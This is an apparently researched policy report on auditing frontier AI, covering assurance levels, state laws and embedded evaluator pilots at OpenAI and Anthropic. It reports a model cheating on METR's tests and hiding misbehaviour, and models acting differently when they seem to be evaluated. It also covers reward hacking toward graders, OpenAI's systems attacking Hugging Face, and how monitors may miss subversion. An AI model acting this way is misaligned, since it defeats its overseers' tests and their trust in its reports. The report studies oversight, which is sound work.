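Each audit level is a single number that combines how much of the company the auditor saw with how thoroughly they looked, so a company could advertise an AAL-1 audit of its safest product as if it covered the whole company. Brundage and colleagues would require each report to state the audit's scope next to its level, but this helps only if the company also states the scope in its advertising.

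### One claim about a misuse filter at two levels

Suppose a developer says that its filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

An AAL-1 auditor switches the filter off and collects 1,000 harmful requests that the model answers. With the filter on, three still get through. The true rate for requests like these is very probably below 1%, so the result supports the claim. But it applies only to the version tested, and the auditor relies on the developer's word that customers get the same filter.

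An AAL-2 auditor repeats the test and also reads the product settings, past incident reports and the records of who may change the filter. Suppose the settings show that, at busy times, the company sends some conversations to a cheaper model without the filter. If those conversations contain 10% of all harmful requests, the company blocks only about 90% of them (0.9 × 99.7%). The company's claim is then false for the service as a whole, even though the first auditor measured the filter correctly.

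The AAL-2 auditor would also ask what happens when somebody keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past the filter after about 230 attempts. The company's ability to notice and ban repeat attackers may therefore matter more than the filter's exact score. Even this auditor could miss an unfiltered version in a part of the company they did not sample.

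### Keeping a conclusion up to date

An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of checks to how fast what is being checked changes. Auditors would review a company's decision-making and safety culture once or twice a year. A release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the product's settings and behaviour.

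Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on. For the filter, these might be the versions of the model and the filter, the score at which the filter blocks a request, and the products that use it. If the company made the filter more permissive because customers complained about needless refusals, the certificate would lose its full status until the auditor reran the 1,000 requests. If 30 now got through, the 99% claim would no longer hold. A new model behind the same filter should also trigger a retest, because it might phrase harmful answers in ways the filter doesn't recognise.

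This depends on someone noticing the change. Researchers are developing ways to detect altered model weights through an API, but Brundage and colleagues say little research has been done on detecting changes to hidden instructions or filters. An auditor without access to the company's settings would often have to rely on the company's announcements, which were too vague for the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

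Nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to trigger a retest. If every small edit required one, certificates would rarely be valid, but if only major releases did, a company could loosen its filter in many small steps without being retested.

### Cost, staff and speed

NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarised public comments to the American government, in which cost and a lack of standards were among the main objections to compulsory audits. One business group put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars and worried about small companies. The later estimate for an AAL-1 audit is similar, but frontier developers are not small companies. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, three AAL-1 audits a year would cost at most $1.8 million, or less than 0.4% of revenue. Staff time and delayed releases might cost more than the auditors' fees. Brundage and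 colleagues expect automation to save some money and would reserve the expensive levels for the greatest risks.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people to assess the safety of frontier AI, including perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and 21 to 50 at METR. Auditing a dozen companies would occupy 240 people if each company needed a team of 20. They suggest that lead auditors hire specialist firms for parts of the work, and that academics train as auditors and work part-time. They think this could provide enough people for audits at the lower levels, but not enough to audit every developer at the highest level.

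In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to confirm that the companies were slowing down. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, asked several experts whether auditors were ready for this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the work "extremely naive". He thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. That would require far more people than the field has.

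Releases also come too quickly for the slower audits. Major models come out about 110 days apart, so a four-month AAL-2 audit will end after the next release. The paper mainly proposes continuous monitoring to solve this, which should work well for settings and known problems. It works less well for a new model's unfamiliar abilities, which somebody has to investigate from scratch.

The models' behaviour also makes audits harder. Researchers at Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behaved differently on the same task depending on who they seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes said in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer models don't.

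Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being audited. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, so auditors would need red teaming alongside such samples.

### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders, since model weights are valuable and details of a filter could help people get round it. Brundage and colleagues answer that financial auditors and security testers already handle sensitive material. Companies could vet the auditors, have them work on the premises, and divide the most sensitive information among different people. In one trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, software let evaluators test models while both sides kept their information private, but the trial used only small models that were not in commercial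 use.

Documents alone may not be enough. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors given a million documents can get no more done than auditors given none, and that they mainly need access to people. The levels include interviews, but at AAL-1 auditors interview only a few key staff.

Under the proposal, the company's board and senior executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Everyone else would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic remove sensitive or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects such decisions to be political and commercial anyway.

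One practical safeguard is to have an outsider check what the company removed. METR has done this for one Anthropic document, reading the full text and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The outsider could also confirm that no important finding was left out of an audit summary.

### Who pays, and who becomes friends with whom

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as a warning about auditors who depend on their clients for income. They would forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and make people wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.

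In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. Frontier AI has so few developers that this limit would be hard to meet. An audit firm that earned all its income from five developers, in equal shares, would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest raising the limit or having auditors also take other kinds of work.

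They would prefer to end direct payment. Insurers could pay instead, or a regulator could collect a levy from the whole industry and distribute it. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026. New York has part of the system needed for a levy, since its new law charges large developers for the cost of administering the law.

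Social ties, like money, can threaten auditors' independence. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Brundage and colleagues list embedded auditors as one way to achieve continuous monitoring, and note that American regulators use them in large banks and nuclear plants. Auditors probably need to spend time inside a company to understand it. A second team that has never worked there could repeat some of their checks, which would cost more but could expose findings that were too lenient.

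### Box-ticking and vague promises

Companies tend to work towards whatever an auditor measures. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, keep some private and write down the criteria for success before they see the results. They also propose an independent body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of public companies in the United States. This body could have another firm repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

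Even good auditors need specific criteria to check companies against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best practice among its competitors on every criterion.

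The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and some companies may do more in practice. The wording of the promises is a bigger difficulty for auditors, because under many policies a company only "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development. An auditor can confirm that the directors considered a pause and decided against it, but that is little evidence of whether the decision was safe. Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

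Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards and generally require only that companies have some kind of policy. Their levels show how carefully auditors checked a claim, so a company could earn a high level for keeping a very weak promise.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

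| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | No fixed tests; the company publishes a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | The same approach |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required |

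Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required extensive testing but was vetoed by California's governor in 2024. SB 1047 also included annual outside audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement.

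The RAISE Act still requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover one of the gaps that worry Brundage and colleagues, since an audit of public products would miss internal models.

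The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An event short of a catastrophe is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured after a model is stolen, tampered with or no longer under its developer's control, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Apparently, neither the flattering version of GPT-4o nor Grok's sexualised images would have counted.

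New York opened registration for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor will check whether the company follows its own published framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, but no state body has an explicit right to see it (DLA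 Piper, 2026), so Illinois officials might see only the redacted version.

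## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Illinois will first require audits in 2028, but outside assessors already examine frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting some of them work inside the companies, an arrangement called embedded assessment. A test from June 2026 shows the limits of assessing models from outside.

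### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

The nonprofit METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. OpenAI provided the final model through an API, along with a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's private reasoning. OpenAI sent updated answers to a questionnaire about risks and a guide to setting up its coding software, and it told METR about some incidents inside the company.

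METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Sol's measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. A model cheats if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

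A made-up case shows why this matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. If METR leaves out the five tasks, the model has three successes in five, or 60%. The last two methods both put the time horizon above 20 hours. METR's actual estimates for Sol were even further apart:

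| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The range is so wide because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

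METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but one reason to bring in an outsider is to get evidence that does not come from the developer.

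METR also found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring, because the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly easy to see, OpenAI's monitoring detected incidents, and the company told METR about them. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But if a later model misbehaves much less, OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the model may have become better at hiding it. According to METR, conventional testing before release cannot determine which is true, because an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

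OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

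### The September pledges

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it coordinated tests of deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. But outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late. A model can do damage while the company is using it internally, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and incident response as on the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

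The first point gained support in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo argues that testing a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that on 12 September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access".

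Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting such access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It is also working with the consulting company Accenture and with SecureBio, another nonprofit evaluator.

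Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, pre-agreed categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes these terms from Anthropic's announcement.

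IT之家 reports that Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, so a favourable assessment could be worth a great deal to it. Taking no money from Anthropic removes one source of pressure on METR, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

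Access does not guarantee a good assessment either. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work inside the company: Apollo; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of OpenAI's description of their work.

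| Assessor | Main question | Scope or duration | Planned access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models and training versions, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in training, and what did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss? | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a separate test of its monitors may follow | Samples of model versions, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
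| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their private reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal signals reveal about problems in training? | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

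METR's June test relied heavily on the incidents that OpenAI chose to report. The assignment would reduce that reliance, because METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI missed, though only within the one chosen training run.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a reader would want to know about the offer when judging Goodfire's findings.

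Apollo and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is especially clear about what OpenAI controls:

| Term | What the agreements provide |
|---|---|
| Payment | Transluce accepts none. OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. |
| Choice of staff | OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. |
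| More access | Transluce can ask for it, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask both groups to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both groups can say how redactions affected their conclusions. |
| Publication | Apollo plans two reports. Transluce controls its own report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
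| Escalation | Transluce first takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because one of the main arguments for embedding assessors was that a model can cause harm before the public sees it. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, so a warning about an internal model would reach people who oversee OpenAI. But outsiders could not tell whether the committee had received a warning or how it had responded.

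Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with staff. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

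The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, which an embedded team will certainly hear. It also gives the company some control over the evidence least likely to appear in documents. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused an attestation will know something is missing but may not know whether it was important.

### How Apollo's four claims fit together

Apollo Research wants to organise embedded assessment around a developer's specific claims, which assessors try to confirm or disprove. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessors' work may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

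Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. The pilot at OpenAI uses nearly the same four:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
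2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

To check the first claim, assessors need training data, earlier versions of the model and records of training changes. The second requires tests, and the third requires logs of what the model did when employees used it. For the fourth, assessors must determine whether the model's reasoning is readable and whether monitors respond to the right signs.

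The third claim is worth little without the fourth. Suppose a model makes five attempts at subversion during internal use. Monitors with an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt would miss all five only one time in 100,000, while monitors with a 10% chance would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An empty incident log is therefore good evidence only if someone has measured how well the monitors work.

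Training records can also improve the tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' requests as reinforcement learning went on. An assessor who saw signs of this in the training data could write a test for it, then search the internal logs for the same behaviour. The assessor could also start with an odd incident in the logs and trace it back to the training that encouraged it.

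Having outside assessors work inside OpenAI and Anthropic comes closer to joining evaluations and audits than Mökander and colleagues or the two government pilots did, because one team would follow the same claim through training, testing and use. The assessors could also ask for records directly instead of hoping another company's auditor would share them.

But they would examine OpenAI's own use of its models, and none of the four pilots audits how the public uses ChatGPT. Transluce may find that OpenAI's tests for manipulation are weak, but it will not sample customers' conversations to check whether ChatGPT is manipulating anyone. An update that flattered vulnerable users could fall outside all four pilots, and the first DSA audit report on ChatGPT may not appear until 2028.

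### The dispute over employee-like access

OpenAI's critics compared the pilots with Altman's promise in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

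Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to raise a concern without management finding out would probably have to go elsewhere. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked.

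OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

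Starting with a limited trial is fair when outsiders will handle valuable secrets, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and with credible partners, but he concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. That criticism seems justified, since Altman promised employee-like access without making it conditional on a trial period.

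By early December, Apollo was complaining that it was not getting even the access described in the November announcement. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks were continuing.

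Chen referred to "initial access," so OpenAI may have meant to provide more later. The announcement could also be read narrowly, because it promised access to "selected" models and "relevant" data without saying which. But even the first stage it described covered multiple models, both public and unreleased, along with test results and monitoring systems. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering much less than most readers would have expected.

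The limited access could greatly affect what Apollo can conclude. Assessors with records from one part of one model's training might find a bad incentive there, but they could not rule out others in the rest of the training. They would also have little evidence for the claims about internal use and detection. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. EconoTimes reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

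Apollo had secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, it might have had to either leave the pilot or publish a report whose weaknesses readers could not see. Chen's reply suggests that using the right can strain the relationship, which matters to an assessor still negotiating for access.

### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

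METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase in pace to help from AI.

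In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. An outsider with only the risk report and an API could hardly have reached that conclusion. Tests of a finished model measure what it can do, but an assessor has to see how the company did the research to know how much AI contributed to it.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is plausible, since an account of how a company sped up its research could help competitors do the same.

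The agreement let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose how much they depended on redacted evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. These terms were clearly better than those of the June test, under which OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information.

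The redactions matter more because the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Two competent assessors might therefore reach different estimates from the same files. If a second group with the same access repeated the analysis, readers could learn whether METR's conclusion depended on its own judgment, without Anthropic having to publish anything more.

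Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not because of its observations of current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have played a part. A dated response from Anthropic to each of METR's findings would show whether it did. The DSA requires a similar document from OpenAI, called an audit implementation report.

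### Minimum conditions and AEF-1

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had tried to set terms for such work soon after the September pledges. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared on 18 September. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and also people who work for evaluators, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce. They ask for five things:

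1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company brings in more than one organisation, and evaluators can say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
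4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators do not have to fear lawsuits or the loss of their funding if they reach an unflattering conclusion.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can see the same relevant systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one on one.

OpenAI's choice of four groups with different skills fits the second condition well. Its agreement with Transluce partly meets the third condition, since Transluce can reach a board committee directly. The ban on results about internal models goes further than the letter allows. OpenAI's right to request the removal of any "non-public information" may also go too far. The assessors' access falls well short of the fifth condition. Goodfire's work may not meet the first condition if it is closer to consulting.

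Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer on access because it uses almost the same comparison with the company's own risk assessors. It also limits redactions to categories set in advance, although the November assessment shows that such categories can still include most of the important evidence.

The letter weakens OpenAI's argument that no standards exist. AI Evaluator Forum had published these conditions two months before the pilots, and the letter also cites AEF-1, the Forum's existing standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. METR had already used AEF-1 in a May report on frontier risks, and Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted it. OpenAI could fairly answer that the industry has not agreed on either document, and the letter says that such conditions still need to be standardised and enforced.

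Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to describe the conditions of its pilot. If other assessors did the same, readers could compare what each of them got to see and who could change their reports. The AI Assurance Levels instead grade how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions, which depends on the quality of the tests as well as the conditions the assessor worked under.

### The White House accord

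Besides their own pledges, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it too. The companies promised, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord set no dates.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December each company has to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

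The commitment to "hire an external auditor" does not specify how independent the auditor must be, which models or products the audit must cover, what criteria to apply, or who can read the results. A company could hire a consulting firm on 31 December to review a single policy and say it had met the deadline. Stan notes that the commitment also sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

METR and Transluce accept no payment for their work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so under a strict reading they might not count as "hired", though they are probably more independent than a firm paid by its client. They also describe their work as assessment or evaluation, and much of it is reviewing tests or running new ones. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and finds this plausible.

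The dates also leave little time for an audit to influence the first review. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the board committee is due to meet. At OpenAI, Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January, so the committee might have at least some of the findings. Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March, even if Apollo started the day OpenAI announced the pilots.

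## A combined process: the order of steps, the division of duties and the shared record

The White House accord gives its signatories until 31 December to hire auditors but does not specify what the auditors should examine. The eight cases suggest how to organise the work. They differ in when the checks took place, what evidence the reviewers had, how independent the reviewers were, and whether anyone could use the results to change a release.

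| Case | Timing | Main evidence | Independence | Power to change a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer plan | Before release and in use | Company documents, model tests, product trials | Outside auditors who need the developer's cooperation | Only if the developer makes access conditional on an audit |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Mostly before release | Fixed tests, staff impressions, A/B test | None | Safety tests could block a launch; testers' warnings could not |
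| OpenAI's forecasts | Before release, with a check afterwards | Replayed conversations | None, though OpenAI registered some forecasts publicly | Informs the decision, with no fixed limit |
| American and Singaporean trials | Test sessions; products mostly in use | Scripts, attacks, users' answers, historical records | A government agency; outside firms working with deployers | None |
| ChatGPT under EU law | Model before release, service yearly | Model tests; internal controls and records | Outside evaluators, with exemptions; an auditor OpenAI pays | The Commission can recall a model |
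| Grok on X | Yearly, before the surge | Risk reports, documents, interviews | Auditors X chose and paid | None before launch |
| Graded company audits | From a few weeks to continuous | From API tests to every system | Outside auditors, preferably with another payer | A certificate can lapse |
| Embedded assessors | During training and internal use | Training records, logs, some staff | Outside groups that need the company's permission | None, but some can warn a board committee |

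No independent tester or auditor in these cases could stop a launch. The European Commission can order a recall, but by then people have already used the model. Only OpenAI, in its forecasts, applied the same measure before and after a release, and it did the checking itself. A better process would keep the measures unchanged, as OpenAI did, have outsiders repeat the measurements, and set the conditions for release before anyone sees the results.

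### Six steps from claim to retest

1. The developer and the deployer state their claims. Each claim includes a result that would prove it wrong.
2. They freeze their measures and test the claims. An outside tester repeats the tests that matter most.
3. They release the product on written conditions, such as a limit on the misbehaviour rate and a plan for withdrawing it.
4. The deployer monitors the product and raises an alarm if a rate or the volume of use changes sharply.
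5. An auditor examines real use with the same measures, then searches for problems that nobody listed.
6. The company responds to each finding and repeats the relevant tests whenever a retest trigger occurs.

"Our chatbot is safe for vulnerable people" is a poor claim because a tester cannot tell what would count against it. A much better claim is "At most 8 in 100,000 conversations encourage a user to stop taking prescribed medicine." A rate is unsuitable for catastrophes, since even one would be too many, so the developer should instead make claims about what the model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack.

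Leading developers already separate these two questions. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, developers typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then their own mitigations. The Forum explains elsewhere that if a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about both capabilities and safeguards. An outside tester who knows the exact claim can look for the evidence most likely to refute it.

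Freezing a measure involves keeping the grader's instructions and fixing the period to be examined. Williams and colleagues set theirs at 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release, so they could not later choose a favourable fortnight. They also planned three checks that an auditor can reuse: whether their list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether they had predicted the direction of each change, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

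Their study also shows why nobody should overwrite an earlier result. When they compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, the *p*-value was 0.13 for the forecasts they made before release and 0.006 for the improved forecasts. The second value rose to 0.047 after they corrected the existing tests' figures, so a reader who saw only the 0.006 would be far too confident.

The release conditions should specify how many people get the product at first, what result would stop the rollout, and who can withdraw the product. The company also has to know that withdrawal works. In the assurance framework that Kim and colleagues proposed, a team with an untested procedure for rolling back a model gets only the second-lowest of four grades. The next grade requires the team to have tested the procedure and assigned people to carry it out.

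OpenAI went through something like the last three steps in 2026, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw failures that the existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. It used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. An outside tester could strengthen this process by confirming that the new tests detect the original failures and that the revised model passes them.

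### Who does each step

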